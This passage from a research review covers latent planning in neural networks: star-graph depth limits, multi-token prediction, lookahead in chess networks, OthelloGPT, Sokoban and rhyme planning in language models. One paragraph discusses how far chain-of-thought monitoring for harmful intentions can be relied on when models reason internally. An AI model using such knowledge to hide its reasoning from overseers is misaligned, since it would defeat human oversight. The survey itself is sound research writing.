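The successes were also scattered across branch counts. At five steps, GPT-4o was nearly perfect with two, three, five and ten branches but no better than chance with four. Qwen3-32B succeeded with four and five branches and failed with two, three and ten. Each ceiling is therefore the best of five attempts, some of which failed at a depth the model could manage, and further attempts might have raised it. The researchers accept that more data might also raise the ceilings, but they doubt it because accuracy drops so suddenly from one depth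 to the next. Their doubt gets some support from Frydenlund's transformer, which failed on four edges despite training on two million graphs with the edges reshuffled on every pass.

The figure for GPT-5.4 measures performance with prompting instead of fine-tuning, because Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune this model. They showed it three solved examples, turned off its hidden reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. On 100 test graphs per setting, its average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six. It was still detectably above chance at seven steps but not at eight. Without the examples, the limit was five steps.

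The researchers treat seven as a lower bound on what training could achieve, because fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting for the other models they compared. But a prompted model draws on whatever it learned in pretraining, which may have included graph problems of many depths. The result therefore shows what GPT-5.4 can do in one pass, but not what it could discover from problems of one depth. Seven is also a weaker achievement than GPT-4o's five, because GPT-4o's accuracy at five was nearly perfect.

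### Signs of tracing back from the goal

The attention patterns of the small transformer suggest that it solves three-step graphs by working backwards. Xu and colleagues measured what share of the final position's attention to the edges went to edges on the correct branch. Evenly spread attention would give a share of 1/k for k branches. The networks that failed on four-step graphs had almost exactly this share, 0.34 for three branches and 0.20 for five. The share was much higher in the networks that succeeded on graphs with three or more branches. For four and five branches, the earlier layers of these networks attended to the goal and the later layers to vertices nearer the centre.

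With two branches, the share was about one half even in a network that succeeded. The researchers think this network may follow one branch and choose the other if the first does not reach the goal. The evidence for backward tracing is suggestive at best, because they did not change any activations to test it. They also looked only at what the final position reads, so their measure would miss edges joined at other positions, as in path-merging.

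When Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on three-step graphs and tested on longer branches, 95 per cent of its errors were vertices on the correct branch but too far from the centre. A model that always traced back the same number of edges would make this mistake. For instance, tracing back two edges leads to the first vertex on a three-edge branch, but only to the second vertex on a four-edge branch.

### Executing a strategy and discovering it

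Several models could handle more steps than they could learn directly. Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on five-step graphs, stayed above chance on graphs of up to eight steps, but when trained on six-step graphs, it never did better than guessing. GPT-4o showed the same contrast, though *The Depth Ceiling* is inconsistent about its limit. The abstract gives eight steps, while the detailed results give four steps beyond the training depth, which would be nine.

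Xu and colleagues conclude that executing a strategy and discovering it are separate problems. A network may have the capacity to trace back eight edges in one pass, but training on long branches alone gives it no signal until the whole procedure works.

Two further experiments support this. In one, the researchers trained models to write out the path backward, from the goal to the first vertex. The language models learned this within about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect on branches of 20 edges. The small transformer also learned most of the settings, but failed on some graphs with many branches. These results show that the method is easy to teach. They don't show that the models could carry out 20 steps internally, because each vertex they wrote gave them another forward pass.

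The other experiment tests internal execution more directly. After teaching the small transformer to write the backward path, the researchers removed the written vertices one by one, starting from the goal, until the network had to give the first vertex immediately. With two branches, it could solve six-step graphs in a single pass, twice the depth it had reached by direct training. With three to five branches, it still managed only three steps. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small network's limited capacity, though gradual training can also fail for other reasons.

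The distinction could explain why Saparov and colleagues' small networks handled lookaheads of up to 20. A network trained on mixed depths could learn to look two steps ahead and build on that to look further. Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that a mixture of lengths helps in this way when a network learns to compose hidden permutations.

But the two sets of experiments differed in more than the mixture of depths. Saparov and colleagues' networks were trained on nearly 9,000 times as many graphs as Xu and colleagues' small transformer, and could attend in both directions. Nobody in these studies trained two otherwise identical networks on the same number of star graphs, one on graphs of a single depth and the other on a mixture of depths. Mixed depths are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the difference in results. They are also not a complete remedy, given the failures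 on larger graphs.

### Predicting further ahead

If the first step is hard to learn because it receives too little training signal, a different training target might provide more, such as multi-token prediction, in which extra outputs predict tokens further ahead. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, using star graphs with two branches of four edges. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent however much data they used. Training the network to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100 per cent with half a million examples. They used the extra output only during training, and the finished network still wrote its answer one token at a time.

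One extra token may be enough because it creates an easier version of the same problem. Suppose the right branch is centre → v1 → v2 → v3 → goal. To predict v1, the network must trace back three edges from the goal, but to predict v2 from the same position, it must trace back only two. A three-edge branch also requires two look-ups, and the small transformer of Xu and colleagues could learn that without help. Once the network can find v2, it needs only one more look-up to find v1.

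An earlier experiment by Bachmann and Nagarajan fits this explanation. They replaced the correct answer tokens in the input with uninformative ones, so the network had to work out every vertex on the path from the graph. Where they reported learning progress for individual vertices, the network learned the last ones first and then the earlier ones, moving back towards the centre. However, the method solved only some of the easier graphs, and the networks often could not fit the training data.

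Multi-token prediction might also help by making the Clever Hans cheat less useful. To test this, Huang and colleagues used binary trees, in which the path forks at every vertex before the goal, so one vertex no longer determines the next. Next-token training then improved with more data and larger networks, as expected if the cheat had been limiting it. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so blocking the cheat can't be its only benefit.

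But the binary tree also has later forks, each with fewer steps left to the goal, so a single path contains easy decisions as well as hard ones. The improvement in next-token training could come from this built-in curriculum as much as from the absence of the cheat.

Huang and colleagues also prove how the extra output helps in a simplified two-layer network, for branches of two edges. In their prompts, the goal comes just before the centre, which is the last token. The extra output has to predict the goal and reads only from the first layer, so that layer learns to look one position back. In the list of edges, the vertex one position before the goal is the one that leads to it. The second layer then only needs to find the goal in the list. Under next-token training, the first layer's training signal passes through a second layer that is still untrained and averages over all positions, which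 pushes the first layer away from looking one position back.

The proof fixes some of the weights in advance and treats the two layers' learning as separate phases. However, similar attention patterns also appeared in an ordinary eight-layer network trained on star graphs with five branches.

Predicting exact tokens far ahead is difficult. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026) proposes the easier task of ranking upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear, which requires only one additional output layer. The table shows the percentage of paths that eight-layer networks got right after training on 300,000 graphs.

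| Training target | 3 branches, length 3 | 3 branches, length 5 | 5 branches, length 3 | 5 branches, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Next two tokens | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Next four tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Next token and order of later ones | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Another form of multi-token prediction, used in the model DeepSeek-V3, solved both graphs of length 3 but neither of length 5, even with four tokens. The score of 0.1 per cent is far below the 20 per cent expected from picking a branch at random, so those networks had not learned to follow a branch reliably either.

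The failure of next-token training at length 3 is more surprising, because Xu and colleagues' small transformer learned three-edge branches. That transformer had to output only the first vertex, while Zuhri and colleagues trained on the whole path. The cheat may therefore harm learning on short branches, where the first step can be learned when it is the only training target. The two studies also used different training settings, so this comparison is only suggestive.

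A third approach, from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025), trains the transformer together with a small second network. Given the transformer's final activations at one position and the next token, the small network predicts the transformer's activations at the following position. The small network does not receive the list of edges, so the activations at the centre must already contain what is needed to continue along the branch. Training adjusts the transformer to put that information there.

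This method solved close to 100 per cent of the graphs in three settings: two branches of nine edges, five branches of four and seven branches of six. The researchers ran each method five times, using only 200,000 training graphs. None of the other methods, including multi-token prediction, solved all three settings. Some of them had done better in earlier studies, which used fewer vertex names and generated new graphs throughout training, so part of the difference comes from how well each method learns from a limited number of examples.

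A nine-edge branch is well beyond the five steps that GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned from final answers. The network still had to choose its first vertex in a single pass, so this is good evidence that the limits Xu and colleagues found come from the training method rather than from transformers themselves.

That matters for a conclusion they draw about safety. Some researchers hope to detect harmful intentions in AI models by reading their chains of thought, which works only if the models cannot do the same reasoning without writing it out. Xu and colleagues see the depth ceiling as support for this approach, provided that similar limits hold for other kinds of reasoning. The support also depends on how developers train their models. Developers already use multi-token prediction in large models, although the version in DeepSeek-V3 was among the weaker ones on star graphs.

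### A star graph stored in the weights

All these networks receive a new graph in every prompt. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* describes a network that instead memorizes a single, very large star graph. In some training examples, the network had to name a vertex adjacent to a given one, and together these examples covered every edge. In others, it received the end of a branch and had to produce the whole path from the centre. The test used branches whose edges the network had seen individually, but never as a complete path.

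Transformers trained to predict the next token solved this version even for massive graphs, and so did Mamba. The first step out of the centre was as ambiguous as before, and the network had not practised on shorter paths. If it had stored each edge as a separate fact, it would have had to chain many look-ups, which should have been as hard to learn as with a graph in the prompt.

The networks appear to have stored the graph as a kind of map. Each vertex has its own vector, and training arranged these vectors to reflect distances in the whole graph, even between vertices that never appeared together in an example. The network can then replace a long chain of look-ups with a single comparison, choosing the neighbour of the centre that lies closest to the goal. The two-layer networks of Cohen and colleagues picked the nearest edge in a similar way.

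This result shows that teacher forcing and a long branch are not enough to cause the failure seen when the graph is in the prompt. The network could still use the Clever Hans cheat, predicting each later vertex by recalling one edge, yet it learned the first step. With a stored graph, every training example can improve the same map. With a new graph in each prompt, the network has to build the map from shuffled edges within one forward pass. Frydenlund also traced much of the difficulty to this step in experiments.

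On large graphs, this success depended on training data that included every edge in both directions. This requirement may partly explain why the networks in *ALPINE*, which learned one graph from example paths, did not join separate routes in the same way. It is also unclear why training produces a map instead of a plain list of edges, which would fit the training data equally well, can be just as compact and should be easier to learn.

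## Chess, Othello and Sokoban: strong play and internal lookahead

A star graph has one hard decision, and the other steps follow from it. In a board game, almost every move is a hard decision because its value depends on what can happen afterwards. Chess programs usually choose a move by searching. They try a move, the opponent's replies and their own answers to those, then score the resulting positions and pick the move that leads to the best result against good play. An average position has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 27,000 sequences of three half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) and more than 20 billion sequences of seven. A neural network that chooses a move in a single forward pass can't go through these sequences one by one, but some such networks still play very well.

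### Chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how closely a transformer can approximate Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion training examples.

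Their largest transformer has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It receives a position and one legal move, and predicts which of 128 equal intervals between 0 and 100 per cent contains Stockfish's estimate. To choose a move, a small program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction. The program therefore compares first moves outside the network, but any calculation of later moves has to happen inside it.

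In fast games on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. The table shows results from a separate tournament between programs and the share of 10,000 chess puzzles that each program solved. The engine Leela Chess Zero combines search with a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which estimates the game's result.

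| Player | Search during play | Rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2,299 | 95.4 |
| Leela, policy network only | None | 2,292 | 88.6 |
| Leela, value network only | None | 2,418 | 95.9 |
| Leela with search | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8 |

The transformer is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. By the usual rating formula, it would score about 9 points in 100 games against that version. Adding search to Leela's networks raises their rating by at least 440 points, so neither kind of network makes search unnecessary.

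Some of the transformer's failures come from its inputs and labels. Its input omits earlier positions, so it can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The training data also label every forced checkmate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether it takes three moves or five. In a won position, the network may therefore keep switching between winning plans without finishing the game. To work around this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were overwhelmingly winning, so the network's rating against people reflects a little help from Stockfish.

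Other failures look more like missed calculation. Most losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder that the opponent punished.

### Why strong play is weak evidence of search

Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorisation can't explain these results. But a network can handle new positions without searching. Stockfish searched when it labelled the data, and the network only had to learn which features of a position predict the outcome.

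Depth provides a rough check, because a very shallow network has little room for a search. Ruoss and colleagues trained smaller transformers with different numbers of layers and about the same number of parameters. The two-layer network still solved 54.7 per cent of the test puzzles. The figure was 40.5 per cent with four layers, 79.5 with eight, 81.3 with 16 and 79.5 with 32. These comparisons are noisy, since four layers did worse than two, but depth helped up to a point. That would fit an internal calculation that needs several steps, but it would also fit a network that needs several layers to recognise complicated patterns.

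The nine-million-parameter version also played Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. The pieces move in nearly the same way, but the network's rating against programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539. This suggests it relied heavily on familiar arrangements of pieces, though a network that searched could also play worse if it evaluated the resulting positions poorly.

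Recognising a pattern can even replace a very long search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, gives the example of a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can never break. A search may run through many moves without establishing that no progress is possible, but a player who knows the pattern can recognise the draw from the arrangement itself. The team's network found the only move that held the draw and evaluated the position as drawn.

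Playing strength therefore leaves both explanations open, and the more direct evidence comes from inside the networks.

### Information about a later move

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of internal lookahead in Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and every square can attend to every other. It scores a move using only the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves on the squares involved in those moves.

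In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The sacrifice is good only because of the later rook move. If the network has taken that move into account, its activations at the h4 square should affect whether it chooses the knight sacrifice.

The researchers selected puzzles that simple rules were unlikely to solve. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and discarded those in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent. Of the rest, they kept those in which Leela gave each of these moves a probability of at least 50 per cent and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles, 2.5 per cent of the original set.

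For activation patching, they altered each position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that Leela no longer favoured the correct move but the small network's preferences hardly changed. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered position into the original. In layer 10, patching the square where the third half-move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Each puzzle also had 61 squares without a special role. Patching the most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, which would lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

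Attention head L12H12 appears to carry some of this information back to the first move. In the example, it would read from h4 and write to g6. Setting just that attention weight to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. On average, this had a greater effect than removing all 4,095 other weights in the head. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so other parts of the network must also contribute substantially.

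Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces, such as a "rook head" that attends along the lines on which a rook can move. When Jenner and colleagues stopped such heads from carrying information away from the landing square of the third half-move, the log-odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect. The network thus seems to use what the piece could do after the third half-move.

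A simple probe, given the square where the first move landed, identified the landing square of the third half-move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15 per cent on a network with random weights. The selection of puzzles helped, because a position with several good continuations has no single later move to predict.

Together, these results are good evidence of lookahead in the selected puzzles. They do not establish how common lookahead is in ordinary positions, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

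### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Probes could recover some information about the fifth and seventh half-moves, but their accuracy fell with each step, and the seventh seemed close to the limit.

The importance of the later squares depended on the pattern of moves. The effect was strong when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had moved to, and the player's next move went elsewhere. It was weak when the player's next move landed where the opponent's piece had just arrived. L12H12 responded to the same patterns whether they occurred at the start of the line or later, which is some evidence of a reusable operation rather than a separate rule for each distance into the future.

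Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of the third half-move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Later moves in both lines therefore affect the decision. But the network need not compare the lines in a separate step for this to happen. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises the combined probability of the others.

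Pattern recognition could explain even the results on longer lines. A network that had learned to recognise "knight sacrifice on g6 with a rook ready to reach h4" as a pattern would also need information from h4. Cruz accepts that these experiments can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The two may differ only in degree, since a network that combines small patterns across several moves already does part of what a search does.

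In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network called BT4. They replaced its attention and feedforward parts with approximations that are easier to interpret, then traced what contributed to each candidate move. Anthropic's researchers had done much the same with the feedforward parts of Claude. In BT4, the computations for different moves ran largely in parallel. The design of the output encourages this, because it scores each move from that move's start and end squares.

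In one position, White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and gave a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that put too much weight on defending the area around White's pawn on g2. A program that tried every legal move and checked for mate would always find the checkmate, so this network does not reliably do even one half-move of exhaustive search.

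The network may still look ahead. The full tree of seven half-moves would be far too large to fit in 64 vectors, but a network could follow just one or two promising lines. It would then look several half-moves ahead on those lines but could miss an immediate mate elsewhere on the board.

### Solutions found and then abandoned

A wrong move doesn't show that the lookahead failed. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. They passed the activations after each layer through the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not.

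Playing strength rose slowly through the middle layers and sharply in the last three. With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, the rating was 993 after layer 5 and 1,117 after layer 11, then 1,356, 1,670 and 2,268 after layers 12, 13 and 14. The large gains began at layer 12, which contains the head that carries information back from the later move. This suggests that the head may contribute to the gains, but the output stage was trained to read only the final layer, so the low ratings at earlier layers may partly reflect information in a form it can't use.

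Puzzles whose solutions the model abandoned showed signs of lookahead similar to those in solved puzzles. A probe identified the third half-move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In the cases with the clearest lookahead, where the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the one important connection in L12H12 removed that move from first place 29.9 per cent of the time.

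Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play overrides these solutions. Of the abandoned solutions, 87.3 per cent involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. When the researchers adjusted the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had abandoned.

This intervention supports their explanation, but it doesn't only recover abandoned solutions. On the general set of puzzles, it also led the network to solve 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had previously solved. The right move in a puzzle is often aggressive, so making the network more aggressive could help whether or not it had already worked out the answer. The unchanged signs of lookahead and the drop caused by cutting the connection are more direct evidence.

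When the researchers ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets, it placed an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move, so the targets did not cause the mistakes. A preference that usually works in ordinary games appears to have carried over to positions where it does harm. Finding a lookahead mechanism in a network is therefore not enough to predict its move.

### Working out an Othello board

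Chess networks such as Leela receive the current board, but a network that receives only a list of moves has to work out the board first, which is a state-tracking problem. The standard example is OthelloGPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the network has eight layers and about 25 million parameters, and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from the moves so far. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that over 99 per cent of its predicted moves are legal. Because the training games were random, predicting legal moves involves no strategy and is not evidence of planning, but it raises the question of how eight layers keep track of up to 60 moves.

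In Othello, a player places a disc to trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. The effect of a move therefore depends on who owns the discs around it, which depends on earlier moves.

Early work used nonlinear probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work almost perfectly if they classify discs as "mine" or "theirs", from the viewpoint of the player to move, instead of black or white. Researchers also edited the activations so that the probes' output matched a different board. The network's predictions then changed to moves that would be legal on that board, so the network uses this information to choose moves.

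*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04 and co-authors, 2024) argues that the network computes a usable board by combining many local rules, not by following an orderly procedure. One unit in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Here Black has just moved and it is White's turn, so "theirs" means black. The table applies the rule to two possible lines, listing the squares from A4 to D4.

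| Before Black's move | After Black plays A4 | Is the rule's update correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, white, white, black | Black, black, black, black | Yes |
| Empty, black, white, black | Black, black, white, black | No, C4 is still white |

In the second case, Black's move must have trapped discs in another direction to be legal, but nothing changes in this line. The rule still pushes the network towards treating C4 as black, and other rules have to correct this. jylin04 and co-authors observed such corrections, with the estimated owner of a square often changing back and forth in the early layers before settling. The rule applies only to this part of the board, not to the same pattern elsewhere.

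Later layers contain rules that connect the board to legal moves. The team counted 1,036 arrangements that can make a move legal, and found units that detected 75.2 per cent of them almost perfectly. But switching off these units in the middle and later layers, except the last layer, lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 per cent on average. Many rules presumably overlap, as in the bag of heuristics for arithmetic. The team could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact method.

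A comment below the report suggests that local rules may suit OthelloGPT because the network can't compute each board from the completed board before it. A transformer doesn't feed its finished result at one position into the early layers at the next.

The tree of composed moves isn't a practical alternative, because it would have to store what each stretch of moves does to every possible board. With 64 squares and three states each, there are up to 3^64 boards, or about 3 × 10^30. Another commenter concluded that a collection of rules may be close to the best method available to a network of this design. If so, the absence of a compact algorithm reflects the limits of the architecture as much as the kind of solution training favors.

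### Plans that grow with time in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked goals. The game rewards planning because boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a search program or a model of how moves change the board.

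The network's stored state contained a plan from which the researchers could predict its actions about 50 steps ahead, and interventions showed that the plan influenced those actions. The plan became longer and better during the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start, which gave it more updates before it had to push a box. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that training rewarded this behaviour. They also extended the network to puzzles much larger than those it was trained on.

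*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the method. The stored state is laid out like the maze, with separate channels for the directions in which a box can be pushed. A high value at a square in the "right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. If a box is several squares to the left of its goal, the network can mark the box's square in the "right" channel, then the next square along, while also working backwards from the goal. Negative values at walls and other obstacles keep paths from going through them.

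The network's weights encode how a push changes a box's position, so it has learned part of a model of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues compare its procedure to planning from both ends. The network doesn't need to build an explicit tree of possible games, because it can extend several stretches of path across the maze in parallel.

These experiments show that training can produce a planning procedure when a network has time to repeat its steps. They are much weaker evidence about transformers of fixed depth, which can't gain extra updates by waiting before answering. If a transformer extended a path by one square per layer from each end, 15 layers could join a box to a goal about 30 squares away. Joining stretches of path in pairs would reach much further in the same number of layers, as path-merging does in graphs, but the Sokoban networks give no evidence that training would produce that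 method.

The contrast between 50 steps in Sokoban and seven half-moves in Leela does not measure the value of recurrence, because Sokoban has no opponent whose replies could change the plan. The recurrent network can also keep improving a plan it has already started, while Leela's policy network has to start again at every position.

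## Planning a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers who study chess or star graphs usually train a special network on a task whose answers a program can check. Writing rhymes is closer to the ordinary use of a language model. To complete a couplet, the model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the end of the first and makes sense in the sentence. It writes one token at a time, so it may need to prepare for the rhyme several words in advance.

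A model writing a rhyming couplet could improvise the second line and choose a rhyme only at the last word, or it could plan by choosing the rhyming word early and writing towards it. Both methods can produce good couplets, so we can't tell from the couplets alone which one a model uses.

### Rabbit and habit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

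The researchers built the same kind of graph as they had for the model's addition and traced it back from "rabbit" to the newline token between the two lines. At that token, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and activated a feature for "green", taken from another poem. They intervened at one token at a time, and only the intervention at the newline changed the last word.

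The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a differently structured line, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This line breaks the rhyme but makes sense, so the injected feature also changed the words leading up to the ending.

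The 70 per cent figure measures how well the model writes towards a word someone else supplied, not how often it chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Anthropic has since developed natural language autoencoders, which convert a model's activations into readable text. The text for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same kind of couplet describes a plan to end with "rabbit". This suggests that the behaviour is not limited to one older model. However, a description of activations is weaker evidence than an intervention on them.

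### A causal definition of planning

Many earlier studies counted it as planning if a probe could predict a model's later words from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a probe would also succeed on a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no plan. They say that a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

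- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token.
- **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

The second condition excludes cases where the model only represents the answer early. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it processes "Texas". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the early answer has not affected the choice of "is".

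Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The simplest task was to continue a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to take the next word into account when choosing between "a" and "an". Of 458 descriptions, 105 required "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

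That model had features for "accountant" active before it wrote the article. Turning such features off made it less likely to write "an". When models wrongly wrote "a", making the features five times as strong often corrected the mistake, even in the models with four and eight billion parameters. The interventions had little effect on examples that called for "a", which is the more common article and the models' default.

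Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a feature for "accountant" raises the score of "an" directly, simply because the two words often occur together. When they changed the planning features while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of it passes through further features that favour one article over the other.

In couplets, by contrast, the largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time but showed little sign of planning the rhyme when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

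At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and activated those for another. The models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but with the steering still on, the model was about as likely to finish with the new rhyme after its original words as after the changed ones.

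In a small minority of the larger model's couplets, a feature prepared a short phrase rather than a line. For instance, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night".

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each kind of target needs its own method of preparing the context. Teacher forcing may also weaken the training pressure to learn it, because a model that would have written "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant".

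### Steering 23 models towards another rhyme

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They reached a more positive conclusion, describing implicit planning as a universal mechanism.

Their method steers a model's rhymes without a dictionary of features. To steer from words that rhyme with "sick" to words that rhyme with "pain", they average the model's activations over 85 first lines with each ending, subtract the "sick" average from the "pain" average, and multiply the result by 1.5. They add this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and let the model write the second line. If that line tends to end in a word that rhymes with "pain", the activations at that token influence the later rhyme. Steering at the last word worked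 in all the models, though less well in a few that rhymed poorly to begin with.

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by checking whether models could recover a second line's rhyme without seeing the first line. They removed the second line's final word, leaving for example "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model supply it. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models recovered that rhyme about as often as they recovered the original rhyme of ordinary lines.

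A separate test used questions whose answer was a noun. Steering models from "elephant" towards "whale" made them write "an" less often and "a" more often, so the planned noun also influenced the article.

| Study | Test of the planned word or rhyme | Test of the words before it | Result in couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Change features for the planned word and check how the line ends | Check whether the earlier words change | Both effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
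| Hanna and Ameisen | Change features for the rhyme sound and check whether the model uses the new rhyme | Check whether the changed words make the new rhyme easier to reach | The first effect in larger models, little sign of the second |
| Maar and colleagues | Add the average difference between two rhymes and check how the line ends | Remove the first line and check whether the second still leads to its rhyme | Both effects, weaker in small models |

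A change in the earlier words is necessary for backward planning but not sufficient, because an intervention can alter a line without helping it reach its target. Hanna and Ameisen and Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the earlier words help produce the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, which could produce the rhyme whatever the intervening words were. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes a small contribution from the second line easier to detect.

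Their test can also give a positive result without a plan for the whole line. The words "bathed in golden" strongly favour "light", even if the model selected "light" only three words earlier. First lines that end in "night" also tend to be about darkness or stars, and the second line may stay close enough to that subject to suggest "light". The two studies are compatible if most of these models usually start preparing for a rhyme only in the last few words.

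### Which token later words read from

The experiment on Claude found a plan at the newline, but most open models don't seem to keep a usable one there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes and activation patching on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme much better at the newline than at the first word of the new line.

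Patching showed that only one model used this information. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one token in every layer with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the other rhyme. Each percentage is based on 100 samples.

| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
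| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

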